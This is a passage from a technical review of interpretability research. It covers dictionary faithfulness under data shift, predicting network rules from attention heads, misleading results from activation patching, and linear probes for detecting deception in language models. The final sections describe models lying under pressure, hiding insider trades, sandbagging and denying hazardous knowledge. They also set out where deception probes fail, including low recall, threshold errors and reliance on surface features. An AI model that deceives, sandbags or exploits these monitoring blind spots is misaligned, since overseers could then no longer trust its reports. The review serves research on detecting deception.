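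For activations $h$ from some dataset, let $M$ be the average of $hh^\top$. The top $r$ eigenvectors of this matrix are the $r$ directions that carry the most energy on that dataset. Let $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ be the projections onto these directions for the familiar and the new data, and $\Pi_{\text{dict}}$ the projection onto the main directions of the dictionary itself. The paper defines the faithfulness gap as

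$$\Delta(\Pi_{\text{dict}}) = \lVert \Pi_{\text{new}} - \Pi_{\text{dict}} \rVert_F$$

It is 0 when the two sets of directions span the same space and $\sqrt{2r}$ when they are at right angles. Lim and colleagues prove two things about it. First, if the dictionary matches the familiar data, the gap can't be large unless $M$ has changed:

$$\Delta(\Pi_{\text{old}}) \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{old}}}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}} \rVert_F$$

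Second, the gap determines, within limits, how much of the new activations the dictionary's directions needlessly lose. With $L$ for the average squared length of the part lost,

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{new}}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; L(\Pi_{\text{dict}}) - L(\Pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2$$

Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $M_{\text{new}}$, and each $\gamma$ is the drop from the $r$-th eigenvalue to the next.

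For example, suppose that in two dimensions with $r = 1$, the new data have energy 9 along one direction and 1 along the other, and the dictionary's single direction is 30 degrees off the first. The best direction would lose 1 and the dictionary's loses 3, so the excess is 2. The gap squared is $2\sin^2 30° = 0.5$, so both bounds also equal $\frac{8}{2} \times 0.5 = 2$.

In a toy network with 256 hidden neurons, the researchers gradually rotated and stretched the input distribution. The gap and the reconstruction error both grew steadily. They then measured the gap in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, another open model, on more recent web text, company financial filings, and prompts designed to provoke false statements. With $r = 64$, the maximum is 11.31.

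| Dictionary | Familiar text | Recent web text | Financial filings | Prompts that provoke false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| GPT-2, SAE | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| Pythia, transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| Pythia, SAE | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

The transcoders behave as the theory predicts. The SAEs fit it much worse because their main directions are already far from those of familiar text, which breaks the theory's assumption. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a gap of about 10.8, so on financial filings the SAE's main directions match those of familiar text no better than random ones would.

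The evidence that a larger gap makes explanations less faithful is weaker. One of the paper's causal scores measures how far the score of the target word falls when the 32 most important features are removed, relative to the effect of removing every feature. On familiar text, the unmodified transcoders scored 1.011 for GPT-2 and 0.746 for Pythia. On the three kinds of new text, they scored 1.017, 1.025 and 0.737 for GPT-2, and 1.091, 0.828 and 1.021 for Pythia. The gap grew in all six cases, but the causal score fell in only one. Scores on different texts are only roughly comparable, but these figures don't show the general loss of faithfulness that the paper describes.

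The paper's remedy, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, adjusts the dictionary to new data in two steps. The first applies the smallest rotation that aligns the dictionary with the main directions of the new activations. The second refits the feature directions by regression, with penalties for departing from that rotation. Both steps have exact solutions, so the procedure needs about 2,000 activations and takes less than three seconds for GPT-2 or Pythia. It changes the features' directions but not which features fire or how strongly.

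For the GPT-2 transcoder on the prompts that provoke false statements, the causal score rose from 0.737 to 0.963, and the error in next-word prediction caused by using the reconstruction fell from 0.0473 to 0.0014. On GPT-2, the method beat every alternative, including retraining the dictionary on the new data, on all measures. On Llama-3.1-8B, the causal score rose only slightly, from 0.7892 to 0.7936.

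The team also tried each step alone on the GPT-2 transcoder. Rotation alone closed the gap completely, but the causal score dropped to 0.44. Regression alone left a gap of 5.88 and raised the score to 0.85. These results count against the idea that the gap is what matters, although using both steps gave the best score. Some of the benefit is also not specific to new inputs, because the method raised the GPT-2 score on familiar text from 1.011 to 1.109. The researchers chose the method's settings separately for each kind of new text, using held-out activations from that text. This is possible when someone knows that a model will read financial filings, for example, but not when the inputs are unexpected, which is the case that worries safety researchers most.

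### Counting or nesting

Friedman and colleagues asked whether a simplified copy of a network behaves like the original on new strings. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone can predict which rule a network will apply to new strings by looking inside it while it processes familiar ones.

They used a single type of bracket and trained networks to label each string true or false. Let $o(j)$ be the number of opening brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$, and $c(j)$ the number of closing brackets. The counting rule labels a string true if

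$$o(n) = c(n)$$

The nesting rule requires this too, and also that no closing bracket comes before its partner:

$$o(j) \ge c(j) \quad \text{for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

The two rules disagree on `())(`:

| Position $j$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| $o(j)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $c(j)$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $o(j) - c(j)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

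The counting rule gives true because the counts are equal at the end, but the nesting rule gives false because the difference is negative at position 3.

Half of the training strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, and the other half met neither condition, so a network could label them all correctly by checking either one. The team trained 270 transformers with one to three layers and varying numbers of heads, random seeds and weight decay, which is a penalty that keeps weights small. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. The team then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal counts but improper nesting. A network that checks nesting would label all of these false and score 100%, while one that only compares counts would label them all true and score 0%.

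Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0%, and 28 scored at least 90%. No one-layer network learned nesting. Eighteen one-layer networks scored about 55% because they looked only at the first symbol and answered true if it was an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, where it mislabels half of the negative examples, so their answers to those strings would not have revealed it. Li and colleagues think the networks learned the rule early in training and that later training suppressed it only on familiar strings. All 18 were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove mechanisms a network no longer uses.

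### Predicting the rule from attention

The networks give their answer at a special token after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined each head's attention from that token. They call position $j$ a violation if $o(j) < c(j)$, as at position 3 above. A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other positions, regardless of which group gets more. They call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. The intuition is that a network that only counts does not need to locate the violations.

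The forecast is that a network with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings will use nesting on new ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head leaned toward nesting, meaning they scored above 50% on the new strings. But the forecast missed about a third of the networks that leaned toward nesting (its recall was 0.68). A network can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention, which doesn't show the hierarchical pattern.

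The team also tested forecasts on held-out networks. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network ranks above a randomly chosen other network. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Basis of the forecast | Held-out networks, training settings seen before | Held-out networks, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head present or not | 0.85 | 0.73 |
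| 15 general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

There is little reason to look inside a network when others with the same settings are available, because the settings alone predict its behavior better. If the settings are new, they are almost useless for prediction, but attention still helps. New settings are probably the more realistic case, though the 0.73 is an average over only six combinations of settings. Crude statistics that make no reference to violations do slightly better than the head that humans can interpret.

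A second test used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. A model could learn to front either the first auxiliary verb or the one in the main clause, which is the grammatical rule. Both rules produce the same question from "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Some models have heads that attend strongly to the main-clause auxiliary in ordinary sentences, and the presence of these heads predicted, with an AUROC of 0.76, whether a model used the grammatical rule.

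### Switching off the heads that predict the rule

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, removing their attention patterns should make networks worse at applying it. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. The result depended on the type of head. In networks with heads that always pick out violations, this ablation lowered accuracy on the new strings, as expected. A more common type, the sign-matching head, attends to violations only if the string ends on one, and otherwise to the remaining positions. In networks with these heads, ablation raised accuracy, even though the presence of such heads is a sign that a network follows the nesting rule.

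Making all attention uniform could push a network into a state it never reaches in normal use, and the results could then be misleading. But the team saw the same pattern when it replaced attention with its average and when it ablated one head at a time. In the English models, ablation changed almost nothing.

The contradiction is weaker than it first looks, because this comparison sorted heads by what they do on the new strings, whereas the forecasts use what heads do on familiar ones. The two often differ, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads switch to picking out violations when the strings are new. When the team sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy. The heads behind the forecasts may therefore play a larger part in carrying out the rule than the paper's summary suggests.

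A bigger problem for ablation as a test is that its effects on familiar strings poorly predicted its effects on new ones. Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. A researcher who ablated attention and checked only familiar strings would have concluded that attention hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms, which *Dead Salmons* describes as a problem for interventions, compensate for the ablation on familiar data but fail elsewhere.

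### Prediction without causal faithfulness

Li and colleagues defend their forecasts by appealing to instrumentalism, an old position in the philosophy of science that judges a theory by its predictions and doesn't require the things it describes to be real. Geneticists have linked red hair to a different response to painkillers, and a doctor can use that link without believing that hair color causes the difference. Similarly, a hierarchical head can indicate which rule a network has learned even if the head doesn't help apply that rule.

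This seems largely right for deciding whether to trust a network with new inputs, because an accurate forecast is useful whatever makes it accurate. But the forecast doesn't show how to change the network. A developer who removed sign-matching heads to weaken the nesting rule would strengthen it. Finding such a correlation also takes many comparable networks. Li and colleagues could look up how hundreds of similar networks behaved on new strings, but the developers of a frontier model have at most a few comparable models. The correlation weakens from 0.85 to 0.73 even between small networks that differ only in their training settings.

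There is also evidence that finding the internal causes of a model's answers helps predict its behavior on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether individual answers from Llama-3-8B would be correct. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two limits. The researchers first found the part of the activation that carries the key intermediate result. For each new prompt, they copied that part into runs on prompts that the model had answered correctly, and predicted a correct answer if the output changed as it should. When they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, this method had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence. It was the best method on 8 of 10 such changes.

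Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole network follows, while Huang and colleagues predict whether one answer is right, so their results are compatible. Huang and colleagues also found that some activations with strong causal effects were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Li and colleagues show that, conversely, a good predictor need not have a causal role.

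Lee and colleagues still list detecting failures on new inputs as a significant challenge for interpretability. They also point to an alternative that requires no explanation of the network, which is to measure how stable its representations are under small changes to the input. Earlier work found that this measure works on new kinds of data where other methods fail. Li and colleagues compared their forecasts with training settings but not with a measure of this kind, so it is unclear how much of their success required looking at attention heads.

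## Interventions that put a network into states it never reaches in use

When researchers evened out the attention in bracket networks, they had to check that the odd results didn't come from putting the networks into states that no real string produces. Patching, the intervention that many researchers trust most, raises the same doubt. A patch can change a network's output as an explanation predicts, but through a pathway that the network never otherwise uses.

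### Patching an activation, or one direction of it

In the earlier example with the capitals of France and Italy, researchers saved a whole activation from one run and copied it into another. But a whole activation carries many things at once, and researchers expect a single concept to occupy only a direction or a few directions within it. Subspace patching therefore replaces only what lies along a chosen direction $v$ of length 1:

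$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot a_{\text{source}} - v\cdot a_{\text{base}})\,v$$

Here $a_{\text{source}}$ is the saved activation and $a_{\text{base}}$ is the one it partly overwrites. The patch changes $a_{\text{base}}$ only along $v$. Researchers often find $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to adjust a direction until patching along it produces the answers a hypothesis predicts.

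A successful patch seems to be much better evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that changing the information changes the output. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that researchers often use interventions as the final test even of features they found in other ways, such as with SAEs. Using interventions this way assumes that the patched states are realistic for the network, which researchers often don't test. Some published experiments multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

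### A direction made of two unrelated parts

A patch along $v$ can work only if the two prompts' activations differ along $v$ and moving along $v$ affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that $v$ can get each property from a different, unrelated direction. One is a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but has no effect on later parts of the network. The other is a dormant direction, which would affect the output if it changed but barely varies across ordinary inputs.

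Two dimensions are enough to show this. Let the output equal the second coordinate, with a base activation of $(-1, 0)$ and a source activation of $(1, 0)$. The first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. Now patch along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$ and the base has $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$ to the base:

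| Patch | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The patch turns a difference the network ignores into a change in a coordinate that is always 0 in ordinary use. A researcher who looked only at the last row would conclude that $v$ carries the concept, even though copying the entire source activation has no effect.

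Makelov and colleagues expect this to happen often in MLPs. Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 neuron activations and maps them to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect on anything later. For almost any concept present in the residual stream, the activations along some directions that have no effect will vary with that concept. If one attention head passes information to another through the residual stream, an MLP between them is therefore likely to contain a misleading direction, even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

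### Names and landmarks

To find a real case, the team used indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues (2023) had traced how GPT-2 small does this. S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and Name Mover heads in later layers use this to find and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing.

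Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction among that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, to try to make the model give the wrong name. Their main score is the percentage of the gap between the right and wrong names' logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities) that a patch removes. At 100% the two logits are equal on average, and above 100% the wrong name's logit is higher on average.

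| What they patched | Gap removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, keeping only what three Name Mover heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

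The learned direction in the MLP closed nearly half the gap, while patching all of the MLP's neurons widened it slightly. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a component that no later part of the network uses. The direction in the residual stream had neither problem, and the team considers it faithful. They also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so such a direction may not reflect anything the MLP learned.

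The second experiment examined how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", DAS found MLP directions that switched the model's answer from one city to the other. Again, the effect disappeared without the ignored component, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing.

This also helps explain a finding by other researchers about ROME, a method that edits a fact by slightly changing one MLP's output weights. ROME works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely imitated its edits by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the ignored component from that direction, the new answer gained less than a thousandth of the probability it could have gained. We therefore can't infer where the model stores a fact just because an edit succeeds.

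### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their main objection is that perfectly good explanations also meet the definition. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is just $x$. Both teams take the third value to be what carries the signal. But its direction also has a component that the output ignores:

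$$(0,0,1) = \underbrace{(0,-0.4,0.8)}_{\text{ignored}} + \underbrace{(0,0.4,0.2)}_{\text{read}}$$

If the input is 1 and the source is 5, patching the third value changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues patch with only the part that affects the output, it rises to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change. The correct explanation would therefore count as an illusion under the original paper's test.

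That figure depends on using the shorter vector without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues patch the direction it spans, which means scaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, and the third value passes. But the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes, because this output depends on only one direction. So with either scaling, the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network. The original paper acknowledges that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the coordinates swaps the two directions' roles.

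The reply's wider point doesn't depend on this arithmetic. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason to expect these to exclude directions that have no effect on later layers. A direction that really carries a variable will therefore usually have a component with no effect on later layers. Wu and colleagues agree that the MLP cases will be common, but regard them as facts about the geometry of representations.

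They also argue that the cases found in real models come from the way the experiments trained and scored the directions:

- The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers. In their own work they routinely see much higher rates, around 85% in one study, so they count this as a failure to find anything.
- The logit score can exaggerate. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half the gap, but the model's answer is the same.
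- The original paper supports its account by showing that activations vary more along the ignored component than along the dormant one. This is a correlation, and neurons that correlate with a concept may have little causal effect.
- In the facts experiment, the team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may have learned only to return the source's answer.

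When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the names task, intervening on the residual stream after layer 8 flipped about 70% of answers and intervening on the MLP flipped 4%, close to the original results. The information seemed to enter mainly through layer 8's attention heads, and no single head was enough.

### Which points survive

The objection to the facts experiment is sound. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) write in the conference version of the original paper that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply. But overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain the names result well, because the team tested those directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

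Requiring a high flip rate would have ruled out the MLP direction, but it would also rule out components that contribute to a behaviour without deciding it alone. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components, each with an effect of this size, would be enough to change the answer.

Calling the effect an illusion is debatable. In the two-dimensional example, patching along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(0, -1)$ and an output of −1, so one could say that the concept is present in two directions whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit that their MLP results allow this reading, but find it unlikely that so many MLPs contain meaningful pairs that cancel almost exactly. The random-weight result supports their view. On either reading, a successful patch shows what a direction can make the network do, but showing that the network normally does it that way takes more evidence.

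### Comparing a part with the whole

In the largest test so far, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares patching each learned direction with patching the whole activation at the same place. Patching the whole activation involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on through that place. The paper proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation pushes the output the opposite way, as in the two-dimensional example, where the effects are 1 and −1 and add up to 0.

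In six small models, patching a direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of swapping the entire input. Summed over all places, more than half of the learned directions' excess effect over whole-activation patching came through attention, as later positions attended to positions that would otherwise have received little attention.

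DAS normally trains with a loss that keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of patching the whole activation, most of the excess over that effect disappeared. This supports the reply's claim that the training set-up matters. It also confirms that successful patches often have effects that the network doesn't produce through the patched location. Even the residual-stream direction that the original paper considers faithful has a larger effect than the whole activation there (140.7% versus 123.6%), so an excess alone doesn't show that a direction is wrong.

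Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend always reporting the two effects side by side. The whole patch is an imperfect reference because it can combine parts of two runs that would never occur together. In one model, patching the activations at two words changed the output about 20% more than replacing the whole input did.

### Keeping patched activations natural

Grant and colleagues measured how far patched activations are from natural ones. They tried adding the difference between two class averages, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and a version of DAS. With all three, the patched activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other. Geometry makes this hard to avoid. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc.

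Some of these departures are harmless because no later part of the network responds to them. But Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which adding a class difference produces the expected answer. In one case, it does so only by activating a unit that is inactive on every natural input. In another example, a patch looks fine in one context but produces an unrelated answer in another, and testing every context is not feasible.

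They partly remedy this by penalizing DAS when a patched activation lies far from the average of natural activations that have the intended values. On synthetic data, training on this penalty alone reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without losing accuracy, and the directions it found worked better on classes outside the training set. They warn that the penalty lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

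*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces that share little information, rather than those with the largest effect, so that researchers can recombine their values more freely. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags statistically unusual patched activations and treats them as harmless if they have little effect on the output. That rule would miss a patch whose effect appears only in another context.

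Steering has the same problem, because adding a large vector can push an activation far from any natural one. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) uses a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, to move steered activations back toward natural ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along the curved surface on which natural activations lie. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, this gave more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that a network's later layers pull some disturbed activations back toward natural ones, and that steering works by moving an activation from one natural region into another.

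Researchers can't answer some questions about mechanisms if they stay close to natural states, because those questions require unusual combinations of activations. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head's measured effect stays the same after an earlier head changes. Researchers generally can't answer this by patching one head at a time. When they patch the earlier head, the later one recomputes its usual response, and when they patch the later head, the earlier one stays as it was. They therefore miss any interaction that appears only when the two heads depart from their usual relation.

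Kadu and colleagues therefore intervened on both heads in the names circuit at once, holding the Name Mover head's output fixed while changing the S-Inhibition head. In the median run, this shifted the Name Mover's effect by 2.62% of its usual size. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. Here, the one-at-a-time measurement held up well under the joint intervention, though the team treats the result as exploratory.

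## Deception probes applied to new kinds of deception

A probe only reads activations, so it can't push a network into an unnatural state as a patch can. But researchers have to fit it to examples, and it may fail on examples of another kind. This matters most for deception, because safety researchers want to catch lies nobody has seen yet, but they can train probes only on lies they have staged or already found.

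### Training and scoring a probe

Most work on deception probes starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). Researchers insert a simple statement, for instance about the size of blue whales, as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The reply is the same both times, so any difference in its activations comes from the instruction. The researchers leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn from whether the statement turns out to be true.

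Logistic regression then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that separate the two sets of activations. For a new reply with activations $h_1, \dots, h_T$, the score is the average over its tokens:

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (w \cdot h_t + b)$$

The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the reply's activations lie along it. To turn the score into a yes-or-no answer, researchers usually run the probe on replies to ordinary requests and set a threshold that flags 1% of them.

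Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of deceptive replies that score above such a threshold. AUROC (or AUC), the ranking measure from the bracket experiments, is here the chance that a random deceptive reply scores higher than a random honest one. If it is below 0.5, the probe tends to score honest replies higher than deceptive ones. The two measures can disagree because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. For example, if every deceptive reply in a new dataset scores 2, every honest reply scores 1 and the threshold is 3, the AUROC is a perfect 1 but the recall is 0.

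Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading, where a model acting as a trader has to explain to its manager a trade it made on a forbidden tip, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on some tasks. They also reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. But in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary replies, instead of from one average score per reply. With the threshold corrected, recall fell to 73.2%.

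Even at the higher recall, most flags would be false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million replies are deceptive. A probe with a 1% false-positive rate would flag 9,990 honest replies. At 96% recall, it would also flag 960 deceptive ones, so about one flag in 11 would be correct. At 73.2% recall, about one in 15 would be correct.

### Results on other lies

Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets of the model's own replies. They also trained 16 more probes, replacing the general instruction to be deceptive with one for a specific type of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The last column shows the best of these probes for each dataset, chosen after the results were known.

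| Dataset | AUROC, standard probe | AUROC, best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (the model has explicit instructions to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts (the model is under pressure to deny something it knows) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The standard probe detects one kind of lie almost perfectly but does worse than chance on another. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations do differ between honest and deceptive replies, but along a different direction from the one the standard probe uses.

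*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one type of true and false statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on two unusual kinds of lie. In one, the model abandoned its original answer, right or wrong, to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the user had asked for false statements, so a true statement counted as a lie because it broke the user's expectations.

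Ying and colleagues found that a single probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them. A general direction existed, but training on one type hadn't found it. Failures like these therefore don't show that models have no general representation of truth, though some researchers have taken them as evidence of that.

They could also predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer. If $w_A$ is the probe's direction, $w_B$ is the direction of a probe trained on the new data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the new activations, the predictor is

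$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, adjusted to give little weight to any direction in which the new data hardly vary. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Computing it requires a probe trained on the new kind of lie, which a developer worried about unfamiliar deception doesn't have.

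The hardest published case comes from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies that Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025. In one of its datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question even though earlier tests showed that it knows it. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's own probe for Llama-3.3-70B has an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset. A probe trained the same way at a different layer ranked the replies well but flagged none of the lies at the usual threshold, much as in the invented example with scores of 1 and 2.

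### Why probes learn surface features

An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, and a deception dataset may have only a few hundred examples. When there are more numbers than examples, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random. There are usually many such directions, and training selects among them by how well they fit the training set. The selected direction may therefore track something that always accompanies deception in that set, rather than deception itself.

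In a 2025 post on sparse autoencoders, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish three things a probe can learn: noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is specific to the training examples, and more data removes it. Spurious correlations hold throughout the original distribution, including its test set, but fail outside it. True signal holds everywhere. A good score on held-out data from the same distribution therefore rules out noise but not spurious correlations.

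Al Zami and colleagues list earlier work in which probes responded to negation, to how probable the text was, to style, or to the mere presence of a scenario about deception, rather than to what they were meant to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that a feature that responds mostly to punctuation distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82. In their dataset, the AI text more often ended in a full stop.

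Pairs with identical replies prevent some of these shortcuts but introduce another. The probe learns whatever effects an instruction to pretend to be deceptive has on the model, including getting it to play a character. This probably explains why the standard probe flags harmless fiction. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. It answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. The team suspects that the probe responds to a mismatch between the truthful answer and the role, in which a lie would be expected.

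### Sparse autoencoders as a remedy

If SAE features correspond to meaningful concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might be less able to learn from formatting. The DeepMind team tested this idea on harmful requests, not deception. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognize harmful intent, then tested them on datasets with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set.

A dense probe, which uses the whole activation, had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training set. Probes that used about 20 features fit the training set and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks.

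The team also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. On familiar data, their AUROC was 0.0018 lower than that of probes trained on the original activations; on the new data, it was 0.048 lower. As with the simplified bracket networks, the information the SAE discards matters much more when the inputs change.

Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on a wider range of tasks. Eight of their 113 datasets had a version with shifted inputs, and on these ordinary logistic regression generalized better overall than SAE probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best SAE feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it fires on the English phrase and not on the French one. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", does not indicate this limitation.

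The dense probe in the DeepMind experiment benefited from the team's inspection of SAE features. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the dense probe would probably have learned them too.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in a comment that the experiment doesn't really test SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help, because using fewer concepts doesn't guarantee using the right ones. He thinks a fairer test would have a person read the labels and decide which features the probe may use. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so the large gap still counts against SAEs. Both points seem right. The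 result is evidence against SAEs as an automatic fix, but it provides little evidence about whether human judgement could improve a probe.

### Choosing principal components

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran something close to the test Marks wanted, with a language model as the judge and principal components in place of SAE features. The principal components of a dataset are perpendicular directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Projecting an activation $x$ onto a chosen set $S$ of components means keeping only the numbers $u_i \cdot x$ for $i$ in $S$. The probe's score becomes

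$$s = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

and everything outside $S$ is invisible to it.

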